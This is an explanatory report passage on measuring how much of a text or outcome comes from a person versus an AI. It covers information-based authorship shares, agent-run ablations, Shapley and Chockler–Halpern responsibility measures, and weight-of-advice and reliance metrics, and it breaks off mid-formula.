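People can also rewrite AI text to hide its origin. Thai and colleagues found that expert editing lowered the EditLens score of AI texts by 0.33 on average, even though the experts weren't trying to fool a detector. Having an AI revise the text with ordinary instructions lowered it by only 0.05. Some commercial tools, called humanizers, reword AI text to evade detection. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues propose a four-category detector that separates who created a text from who edited it, since rules may treat a disguised AI text very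 differently from a polished human one.

The NeurIPS chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, based on high scores or on lower scores combined with other evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. They requested version histories for another 123. Each history had to include the paper before any AI writing, just after the heaviest AI edits, and in its final form, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. Authors who had followed the rules but not kept their earlier versions would have had difficulty providing this.

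## Measuring how much information the person supplied

The informational share that Xie and colleagues proposed can help estimate how much of the information in a peer review worded by AI came from the reviewer, if the prompt still exists.

### Calculating the share

A token with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Suppose the engineer asks for a manual page explaining that the shop tries a failed charge three times. Without the prompt, the model gives the word "three" a probability of 1 in 16, so it carries 4 bits. With the prompt, the probability is 1 in 2 and the word carries 1 bit. The prompt accounts for the other 3 bits.

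The page's self-information, I(y), is the total surprise of its tokens without the prompt. The conditional self-information, I(y|x), is the total with the prompt. The human share is the drop from the first to the second, divided by the first. If the page carries 400 bits without the prompt and 300 with it, the human share is (400 − 300) / 400, or 25%. The model only rates the tokens already on the page, so it doesn't have to generate the page again.

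The other 300 bits reflect the program's random choices among possible next tokens. Some of these choices changed the meaning, but others only decided between words like "shop" and "store", so the bits aren't all ideas from the AI. Raising the temperature therefore lowers the human share even when the prompt stays the same, as Xie and colleagues found. Asking for a longer article from the same title lowers it too, so the share doesn't measure a person's effort.

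### Tests with more and less informative prompts

Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts in each of four domains: paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They prompted language models first with the full text to polish, then with only a summary, then only the title, and finally only a subject of a few words (they skipped this last step for poems). The measured human share tended to fall at each step in every domain.

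*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) repeated the test on 30 news articles with Llama-3.1-8B and got the same order.

| What the person supplied | Average human share |
|---|---|
| Full article, for polishing | 85% |
| Summary | 71% |
| Title | 54% |
| Subject | 49% |

Xie and colleagues also had three annotators compare 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and choose the one with the higher human contribution. The majority agreed with the formula in 95.93% of pairs. The test included only pairs whose measured shares differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The annotators' instructions also defined human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output, which is the formula in words. Their agreement therefore shows that the formula ranks texts by this definition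 much as people do, but not that people would choose this definition themselves.

Companies often keep their models' token probabilities private, so Xie and colleagues tested whether a different model could do the scoring. They used two open models to score news articles by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others, and the shares still fell in the expected order. The percentages depend on the scoring model, so 40% from one scoring model isn't comparable to 50% from another.

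They then applied the formula to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Requests to edit or rewrite text generally had higher human shares than requests for help with creative writing. The two examples they present scored 92.86% and 16.14%. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true shares in such conversations.

### What the AI would have written anyway

The human share in the table was 49% for a news article, even though the person supplied a subject of only about four words. One likely reason is that the formula compares the prompt with no prompt at all. The person therefore gets credit for asking for a news article, which by itself makes the opening and style much easier to predict.

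In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) argue that the comparison should start from a plain description of the task. Suppose the request "write a manual page about failed charges" alone would reduce the page's surprise from 400 bits to 340. The engineer's details then account for only the drop from 340 to 300, or 12% of the 340 bits left after the plain request.

One method uses facts instead of the original wording, and it doesn't need the prompt. A program extracts the facts from a news article, and a model writes a new article from them. The same model then measures how surprising the new article is, given only the headline. The program deletes facts and repeats the writing and measuring steps until the new article is no more surprising than text based on an article the model wrote from the headline alone. The score is the fraction of the facts it had to delete.

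The median score was 0.7 for 100 human-written news articles and 0 for articles that the model had written from their headlines. After an AI translated the human articles into German or Korean and back, they scored close to the originals. But articles written by a different model or reworded by a paraphrasing tool scored as partly original, although nobody had added any ideas. Sharma and colleagues warn against using the score as proof of authorship or as grounds for a penalty. A person can write an article without help and still include only ideas that the model would have produced.

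### Estimating a minimum without the prompt

Xie and colleagues also propose a version for texts whose prompts are lost. Different prompts can lead to the same text, including a prompt that contains the whole text and asks the AI to repeat it, so they estimate only the smallest human share that could plausibly have produced it. They assume that a plausible prompt would leave an average surprise of at most b per token, which gives

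minimum human share = 1 − b / (average surprise per token without a prompt)

For Llama-3, b is about 0.79 bits. If the 400-bit manual page has 400 tokens, it averages 1 bit per token, and the minimum is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, or 21%, just below the 25% calculated with the prompt. The prompt-free version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

The result isn't a guaranteed minimum. Xie and colleagues set b to the average surprise per token in the model's answers to 2,500 real prompts, plus one standard deviation. Some AI outputs are more surprising than that, and for those the supposed minimum is higher than the share calculated with the prompt. The estimate also depends only on how predictable the text is, so unusual wording raises it whether the person or the AI chose the words.

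### Copying a random string

Suppose the engineer tells the agent to include a long random reference code in the manual page. Without the prompt, the code is almost impossible to predict and carries 100 bits. With the prompt, the model only has to copy the code, which then carries 5 bits. The page's total surprise is now 500 bits without the prompt and 305 with it. The human share rises from 25% to 39%, although the code is of no use to customers.

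Amin and colleagues show that the share for a whole text is always an average of the shares for its parts, weighted by each part's surprise. Here the code is a tiny part of the page by length but has 20% of the total surprise, so the share for the whole page is 80% × 25% + 20% × 95%, or 39%.

They tested this on seven models by adding eight random codes to requests for news articles. The codes raised the average human share by 13 to 27 points, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a title with eight codes scored higher than a summary containing the article's key ideas. They then rescored the same articles with the codes removed from the prompt but kept in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average human share dropped from 85% to 15%. A company with the full prompt and a teacher with only part of it could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

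The version without a prompt has a similar problem. Adding the codes to 300 articles raised the average estimated minimum from 36% to 68%, because random codes are hard to predict.

Xie and colleagues had tested two ways of gaming the measure, telling the model to choose words it rarely uses and telling it to mimic human writing. Neither had much effect, because these instructions don't reveal which words will appear, but the researchers acknowledged that more sophisticated attacks might work. A reader would easily notice random codes, and subtler attacks had much less effect. Requiring two particular words, for example, raised the share by only about 3 points.

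The problem can also arise when nobody is trying to cheat. An engineer's instruction to a coding agent often contains file paths, function names and error messages, and the agent copies them into its work. The payment draft's human share of 30% could come largely from such strings and include little credit for the decision to retry failed charges. But ignoring all rare strings would remove legitimate contributions, such as a measurement in a scientific abstract. Amin and colleagues recommend showing which passages the credit came from, so that a person can judge whether they matter.

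### Who wrote the prompt

The formula credits the person with everything in the prompt. If the engineer asked one AI for a detailed plan and pasted it into another, the first AI's ideas would count as the engineer's.

A better scoring model can't determine whether the person or an AI wrote the prompt, because the prompt and the finished text may be identical in both cases. Suppose the person's true contribution is 60% if they wrote the prompt and 0% if an AI wrote it. An estimate of 60% could be wrong by 60 points, and even the safest estimate, 30%, is wrong by 30 points either way. Amin and colleagues prove that no method based only on the conversation and the text can avoid such errors. A log of how the person wrote the prompt could help.

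### Choosing and editing drafts

A person can also contribute by rejecting what the AI produces. If the agent writes eight drafts and the engineer picks one, the choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, less than 1% of a 400-bit page. The basic formula leaves out these bits, because the number of drafts the engineer discarded doesn't change the probability of the chosen one.

Yet the choice may matter more than anything else the engineer did. Suppose seven of eight drafts of the payment code would charge some customers twice, and the engineer notices and picks the one that wouldn't. The 3 bits reflect how many drafts the engineer chose from, not how much harm the other seven would have done. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, editing and compiling AI output can be a significant creative contribution. They also caution that the informational share doesn't measure creativity or originality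 and shouldn't by itself settle who counts as the author under copyright law.

Edits made after the AI has finished cause a different error. Suppose the engineer adds a closing sentence to the manual page by hand. It carries 100 bits, and the original prompt doesn't help predict it. Applying the formula to the edited page gives (500 − 400) / 500, so the human share falls from 25% to 20% even though the engineer contributed more. If a log showed who wrote the sentence, its 100 bits could be credited to the engineer, and the share would be 200/500, or 40%.

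### Long conversations, images and code

In a long conversation, a person's messages may repeat the AI's ideas. Suppose the agent suggests waiting two seconds before each retry and the engineer replies, "Yes, wait two seconds." If the formula treats all the engineer's messages as the human input, the engineer gets credit for the agent's suggestion.

Xie and colleagues tested conversations with up to three rounds, using the version that needs no prompt. The estimated human share usually fell when the AI added details but barely changed when it corrected grammar. The test compares successive drafts but doesn't divide credit between individual messages.

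Kim and colleagues traced requirements instead of information, and also recorded whether something one party did prompted the other to state a requirement. In a small sample of requirements that users introduced under the AI's influence, 60% came after the AI supplied a draft or other material for the user to react to. Their method would identify the agent as the source of the two-second wait, but it doesn't measure how much of the finished text came from each party.

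Xie and colleagues haven't tested their formula on images and say it may not apply to them directly. The closest thing to an informational share for images is a rough count in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay by the blogger Gwern, who estimates that one of his AI-generated illustrations contains less than 65 bits of human input. The text prompt and five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four images each account for under 20 bits. The rest comes mainly from a style reference and Gwern's earlier ratings of other images. Gwern estimates that the illustration has about six times as much information as a typical blog image but took perhaps 100 times the effort.

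Xie and colleagues haven't tested their formula on code either. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) proposes a related measure that could apply to programs and mathematical proofs. It counts how much computation a prompt saves, because many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A good hint can shorten that reasoning without making the answer more likely at the outset. In a small experiment with school maths problems, Pass gave a model the correct first step of each solution. In five of the six problems where this hint helped most consistently, it made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer immediately. Xie and colleagues' formula would have given the hint a negative share in those cases.

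When a program can check the result, Pass's measure no longer depends on the exact wording. If the model typically needs 160,000 tokens to find a proof that passes the check, and 10,000 with a hint, the hint reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 16 and counts as log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A random code would count as 0 bits because it doesn't help the model find a proof. The hint may count as far fewer bits for a stronger model that would have found the proof quickly without it.

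For the payment change, the check could be a set of automated tests. An instruction to prevent duplicate charges would then receive credit for helping the agent pass them, but only if they included a test for duplicate charges.

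## Removing or replacing the AI's part and running the work again

Ablation means removing or replacing one party's contribution and running the process again to see what changes. It requires a way to repeat the work, whereas a detector needs only the finished text. For example, an automated test for duplicate charges can help measure an AI agent's counterfactual contribution to that failure.

### The steps of an ablation

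To find out how much the coding agent contributed to the double charges, an investigator would go through six steps:

1. Choose the outcome and a way to check it. For example, a program could send simulated charges to the payment service, drop some of the replies, and record a failure if any customer pays twice.
2. Restore everything to the point just before the agent started, including the project's files, the engineer's instruction, the model version and its settings.
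3. Remove the agent's draft or put a stated baseline in its place, such as a draft by another programmer.
4. Let the editing and review continue as they did before.
5. Repeat this many times with the baseline, and equally often with the original agent.
6. Compare the two failure rates and give a confidence interval for the difference.

Reruns with the original agent are still needed even when the original outcome is known, because a language model picks its tokens partly at random and the same agent might not make the same mistake again. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 143 recorded runs of AI agents in a simulated retail back office. Five times per run, they repeated the agent's own action at the restart point and let it continue. The original outcome came back at least four times out of five in only 103 of the runs, even though they had already set aside failures that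 the agents didn't repeat.

Canale and Soulis therefore subtract a placebo, the success rate of reruns that keep the original action. If an agent succeeds in four of five reruns with a corrected action and one of five with the original, the correction gets credit for 60 percentage points instead of 80. Before each rerun, their program also repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every result exactly matches the recording.

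Five reruns give only a rough estimate. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports each failure rate with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works for small samples. If none of five reruns ends in a double charge, the 95% interval still extends from 0% to 43%.

Small differences take far more runs to measure. For the earlier 3-point difference between the agent's code and hand-written code, 100 runs of each would give an interval from about −4 to 10 points, so the agent might have lowered the risk. With 1,000 runs of each, the interval would be from about 1 to 5 points.

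### What to put in place of the AI's part

The simplest ablation deletes something and puts nothing in its place. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, gives the general formula for one event e in an agent's run:

effect of e = score of the run − score of the run without e

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this to search by deleting one of the ten documents an agent saw at some step and replaying the search from there. This works because the agent can carry on with the other nine. Deleting the agent's lines from the payment service might leave a program that doesn't run. Such a program would never charge anyone twice, but we would learn little from that about the agent's contribution. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces a step in a failed run with an alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds.

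The table shows how much the result depends on the alternative. It adds two baselines to the ones used earlier for the payment case, and the rates are again invented.

| Baseline | Double charges per 100 | Contribution of using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No retries at all | 0 | 8 points |
| A payments specialist writes the code | 1 | 7 points |
| The engineer writes the code | 5 | 3 points |
| The same agent with another model | 8 | 0 points |

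If the shop had no specialist, the 7 points describe an option it never had. The last row shows only that switching to that particular model would not have helped, perhaps because both models learned the same common way of writing a retry. The agent may still be at fault. A shop choosing between models needs the last row, but one deciding whether agents should write payment code at all needs the third.

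The same procedure can measure what people contributed. Shah's software can change a run in five ways: it can swap the model, let the agent choose again, force a particular action, change what a tool returned, or edit the conversation. An investigator could edit the conversation to add "never charge a customer twice" to the engineer's instruction and see how often the agent still makes the error.

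### When changing one thing makes no difference

Replacing one contribution at a time is a version of the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome, as with the two companies that each dumped enough poison to kill the fish. If one of the engineer's own 50 lines also resent charges as new ones, correcting either faulty line alone would not change the outcome, and both measured contributions would be zero.

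Decisions can have this structure too. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss US states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner by deciding differently. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap, and having the board decide first doesn't close it. A team would create the same gap if it blocked a change only when an AI reviewer and a human reviewer both objected. If both approved a faulty change, neither reviewer's objection alone would have stopped it.

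In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for someone who could have prevented the gap itself. If a conference paper gets no review because nobody assigned a reviewer, they hold the committee chair responsible. By the same reasoning, the shop's investigator should ask who decided that one objection wasn't enough.

Joint causes can make the total of the measured contributions too high, as in the payment case, where they added up to twice the actual risk. Shah points out that the total can also come out close to zero when a failure requires two steps to both go wrong. This happens if the investigator tests one step while letting the other run afresh each time, because the other step then usually goes right and there is no failure to explain.

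### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with sufficient causes by counting how far each one was from being decisive. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

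In the case with two faulty lines, correcting one would make the other decisive, so the agent's line and the engineer's line each get 1/2 instead of 0.

These degrees aren't shares of a total. The degrees of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, and those of the eleven voters in the unanimous one add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree doesn't behave like a probability, and gives an example in which one voter controls 8 votes and another 3. If all 11 votes go to the same candidate, the first voter has a degree of 1. The second has 1/2, because their 3 votes would be decisive if the first voter split the 8 evenly. If the rules forbade splitting, the second voter could never be decisive and would get 0. An investigator who uses this measure has to state which changes count as possible.

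The definition of a cause also affects the result. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. An established definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though nobody would have poisoned the coffee without it. The paper proposes a definition that accounts for why each party acted as it did and tests it on a simulated card game. The players' degrees of responsibility changed by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the attribution method.

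The degree of responsibility measures causation, not what a party must answer for. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a party considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

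The second engineer in the payment case could have a degree of responsibility of 1 if a careful review would certainly have caught the fault. If that engineer believed that 1 in 50 such changes had such a fault, the degree of blame is 0.02. If any competent reviewer would have known that the rate for payment code is 1 in 5, an investigator could use 0.2 instead. Chockler and Halpern describe a lawyer making this argument about a doctor who should have known a drug's side effects.

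### Dividing the payment failure with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, an average over joining orders, has an exact formula. If v(S) is the probability of harm when only the parties in group S play their part, and there are n parties in all, then party i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of parties in the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the parties in S come before i.

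In the payment case, the "parties" are three departures from good practice: the incomplete instruction (P), the agent's error (A) and the cursory review (R). The table gives invented probabilities that customers pay twice.

| Departures that occurred | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1 |
| P and A | 0.2 |
| A and R | 0.6 |
| P, A and R | 0.9 |
| Any other combination, or none | 0 |

These risks are much higher than the earlier 8 in 100, which applied before anyone knew whether the agent would make the error. Even after the error, a complete instruction still lowers the risk, because the reviewer can check the code against it.

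There are six possible orders. If the review comes first, then the agent's error, then the instruction, the review leaves the probability at 0, the error adds 0.6, and the instruction adds 0.3, bringing it to 0.9.

| Order | P adds | A adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, A, R | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| P, R, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A, P, R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, R, P | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R, P, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
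| R, A, P | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.467 | 0.317 |

The averages add up to 0.9, the full probability of harm. The agent's error accounts for 52% of that total (compared with a volume share of 60–75%), the cursory review for 35% and the incomplete instruction for 13%. Correcting one departure at a time would instead give 0.9 for the error, 0.7 for the review and 0.3 for the instruction, which add up to more than twice the actual probability.

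### How easily the shares change

Suppose the 0.6 for A and R comes from an experiment with 20 reviewers. Each had a complete instruction and 40 seconds to check the agent's faulty code, and customers paid twice in 12 of the 20 cases. The 95% Wilson interval for this probability is 0.39 to 0.78. The table shows how this range affects the shares when all the other probabilities stay the same.

| Probability for A and R | Agent's error | Cursory review | Incomplete instruction |
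|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.78 | 55% | 39% | 6% |

The agent's share barely changes from the bottom row to the top, but the instruction's share more than triples. An investigator who reported only "13%" would make the result seem far more exact than it is.

The shares also depend on how the investigator lists the departures. Suppose the review was cursory because the reviewer was in a hurry and the shop had no minimum review time, and either a patient reviewer or such a rule would have led to a careful review. If the investigator lists these as two departures, each gets 24%. The review's combined share then rises from 35% to 48% and the agent's falls from 52% to 41%, even though the events and probabilities are the same.

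Changing the agent's baseline has a larger effect. The calculation so far compares the agent's error with code that has no such error. If the alternative was a programmer who would have made the same error half the time, the agent's share falls to 27%, while the review gets 54% and the instruction 19%. These are shares of a slightly smaller total, 0.85, because some risk would have remained even with a complete instruction and a careful review.

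### Why the Shapley split is a convention

Supporters of the Shapley value point out that it is the only method that satisfies four fairness rules, as a 1985 theorem proves. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) lists them: the shares add up to the total effect, a party that contributes nothing gets nothing, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and a party's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more.

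The theorem doesn't show that causes actually divide in this way. In the payment case, the agent's error alone produces a probability of 0.1 and a cursory review alone produces a probability of 0, but together they produce 0.6. The extra 0.5 exists only because both occurred. The Shapley value assigns 0.25 of it to each, and rerunning the work can't show that this split is more accurate than assigning 0.4 to the error and 0.1 to the review. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't follow even the first rule, since its degrees don't add up to a fixed total.

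Qi and colleagues raise a different objection, that the Shapley value tends to assign blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's intuitions about working together. They also want to judge an AI by what it should have taken into account, which a probability of harm doesn't include.

The calculation can also take a lot of computing time. Three departures require 8 probabilities, one for each combination, but 20 departures would require more than a million. Shah's software therefore samples some of the possible orders and reports a confidence interval for each share. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find the causes that matter for degrees of responsibility without checking every possibility.

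### Causal models of people and AI working together

When researchers can't repeat the work, they can use a structural causal model to calculate what would have happened if one action had been different. The model is a set of equations that determine each event from earlier events and a chance term. A program first works out which chance terms fit what happened. It then changes the action, keeps those chance terms and recalculates everything that follows.

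Qi and colleagues applied their causal framework to two kinds of decision. In the first, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders for essays by eighth-grade students. Agreement with the official grades was 0.478, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the researchers took the remaining 0.522 as the degree of blame. But this assumes that human graders would always produce the official grades. If two other human graders would have reached an agreement of only 0.8, the loss from using GPT-4 would be about 0.32.

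Their second study used 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled as showing pneumonia or not. A weak neural network stood in for the AI and passed the cases it was unsure about to a stronger network that stood in for the doctor. The pair made 158 errors. The stand-in doctor working alone would have avoided 73 of them and made the other 85 anyway, including 83 on X-rays that the AI had decided by itself. These numbers leave out any X-rays that the AI got right and the stand-in doctor would have got wrong, so replacing the AI might have reduced the total by fewer than 73.

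In real work, a person also reacts to what the AI does. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. An ablation would then make that recommendation falsely look like a better treatment.

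To isolate this effect, they compare three scenarios. In the first, the AI makes the other recommendation. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI acts as it actually did, but the clinician acts as they would have in the first. The difference in outcome between the third and second scenarios is the part of the effect that occurs through the clinician's actions.

The later *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* divides the whole effect. In one simulated case, the treatment failed but would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 54% of the override's effect came from the change in the patient's condition, and 46% from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's later responses should receive 73.5% of the blame for that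 decision instead of all of it.

They also simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up, but the formula guarantees that, so the experiment doesn't test whether the split is right.

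The simulated clinician's share of the effect through later actions fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. This share makes sense as a measure of influence but would be a poor measure of responsibility, because a clinician whose job is to check the AI's recommendations could reduce their share by approving all of them.

The simulator's patients and clinician are both computer models. The calculations also need an assumption about how chance works, because different sets of equations can fit the same data but imply different results for what would have happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often don't hold in reality, and suggest reporting bounds instead of single numbers.

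Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value to parties whose actions have uncertain results. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. They crash only if neither stops, which gives these probabilities:

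| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 goes to nobody, because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked. Both cars did the same thing, but the first gets more because its brakes were more likely to prevent the crash. Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group under consideration does its best to avoid harm, which is a demanding baseline. A comparison with typical drivers would give different numbers. Mu and Najib prove that their method has several fairness properties, but demonstrate it only on small invented examples.

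### What a rerun can't restore

Reruns need the same version of the model. If its developer has withdrawn that version, running a newer one measures what a different model would have done. Shah notes that even the same version, when it runs on a company's servers, can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, because small rounding differences depend on how the servers group requests. A model on the investigator's own computer can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time and starts from the same random seed.

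The agent's tools also need to behave as they did in the original run. A rerun must not charge real customers, so the shop needs a simulated payment system, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

A rerun can also quickly turn into different work. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) compares runs of a web-browsing agent before and after removing one action. Over the next three steps, the agent's actions matched in only 22–28% of pairs. If a rerun of the payment work avoids double charges, the agent may have avoided the original error, or it may have written a different program with other faults. A test that checks only for double charges wouldn't distinguish between the two.

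People are the hardest part to restore. The second engineer now knows about the faulty line and can't review the code again as if for the first time. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) handles a similar problem in conversations by changing one of the AI's replies and replaying the user's recorded messages unchanged. This isolates the effect on the AI's later replies, but the user might have responded differently to the new reply. Replaying the first engineer's 30 edits on a different draft would make even less sense, because the lines they changed might not exist in it.

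The investigator can ask other engineers to review the code without telling them about the fault. If 14 of 20 miss it when given 40 seconds and 3 of 20 miss it when given twenty minutes, the short review raises the risk of missing it. But this result describes engineers like the reviewer, and this particular reviewer might have missed the fault in twenty minutes too. For decisions that come up often, an organisation can withhold the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases and compare the outcomes, so nobody has to redo a decision as if they hadn't seen the advice.

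## Measuring the AI's pull on a human decision

The AI's influence on a decision can't be measured by counting lines. When a loan officer refuses an application after reading an AI's advice, the file records only the refusal, and the officer might have refused without the advice. Researchers therefore either ask people to decide before and after seeing the advice, or compare decisions made with advice to decisions made without it.

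### Weight of advice

Suppose the engineer at the online shop estimates that testing the payment change will take 100 minutes. The coding agent advises 160, and the engineer settles on 145. The weight of advice is how far the engineer moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means the engineer kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the engineer adopted the advice. The weight is negative if the engineer moved away from the advice, and above 1 if the engineer overshot it.

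If the agent had also said 100, the formula would divide by zero and the weight would be undefined. The advice might still have had an effect, because an engineer who hears the same number from the agent may feel surer and stop checking. Near agreement can also distort the weight. If the advice is 102 and the engineer moves from 100 to 105 for an unrelated reason, the weight is 2.5.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. On average, they gave advice from a single "enterprise" AI a weight of 0.38. When people saw advice from this AI and a personal one together, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own first forecast.

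The two kinds of figure aren't quite comparable, because the fitted formula gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone moves 8 of the 10 units towards the advice in one round and 20 of the 100 units in the next. The two weights, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5, but fitting one weight to both rounds by least squares gives 0.21.

Weight of advice also requires a first estimate, and asking for one can change what people do. An engineer who has written down 100 has already thought about the tests and may want to defend that number, while one who sees the AI's 160 straight away may never form an estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction, partly to rule out anchoring solely on the AI's. Laboratory studies often require people to make that prediction first. In *Is Conversational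 XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged loan applications from eleven facts about each applicant before they saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI's pull may well be stronger at a bank where staff see its prediction from the start.

When advice is text rather than a number, a program can measure how similar the final answer is to it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) did this for people writing plans. When participants had asked for the AI's advice, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to that advice, compared with 5% when they had declined it. The AI didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, because participants chose when to ask, and those who were less confident in their own planning asked more often.

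### Switching and reliance rates

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that, of the usual measures, only weight of advice suits numerical estimates. For yes-or-no decisions, which can't move part of the way toward the AI's advice, researchers often count the times people switch their answer.

Suppose the shop adds an AI reviewer that recommends approving or rejecting each change to the code. In a test, engineers decide on 100 changes, see the recommendations and decide again. Their first decisions match the AI's on 60 changes and differ on 40. They then switch to the AI's answer on 26 of those 40, so the switch rate is 65%.

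The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, is 86%. It is higher because it includes the 60 changes on which the engineers had reached the same answer on their own. A log of only final decisions can't separate these from the changes on which the engineers switched to the AI's answer.

Neither rate shows whether the engineers were right to switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore looks separately at disagreements where the AI was right and disagreements where the person was. Suppose the 40 disagreements turned out like this:

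| | Engineers switched | Engineers kept their answer | Share that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| AI was wrong | 6 | 9 | 40% |

The engineers followed the AI 80% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* reports the complement of the second figure, the 60% of cases in which people rightly relied on themselves.

Researchers agree less on how to classify cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, compares three ways of classifying decisions. If the engineers and the AI were both wrong on 10 of the 60 changes they agreed on, the traditional view counts these as over-reliance, for a total of 16. Another view counts only the 6 wrong switches. The lower total is the better measure of the AI's pull, since the engineers made the other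 10 mistakes before they saw any advice.

Even experts can often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every mammogram had a suggestion, we can't tell how much of this gap arose because wrong suggestions lowered accuracy and how much because correct ones raised it.

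### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the person's share over a long run of decisions. If Z is the action taken and Y is the information from the machine, then

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the action, or its average surprise in bits. H(Z|Y) is the average surprise that remains once we know what the machine reported. The formula resembles the informational share, except that this remaining surprise counts as the person's contribution.

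Suppose the AI reviewer recommends rejecting half of all changes, and an engineer follows nine of every ten recommendations of either kind. Without knowing the recommendation, approval and rejection are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. With it, one answer has a probability of 0.9, and the remaining entropy is

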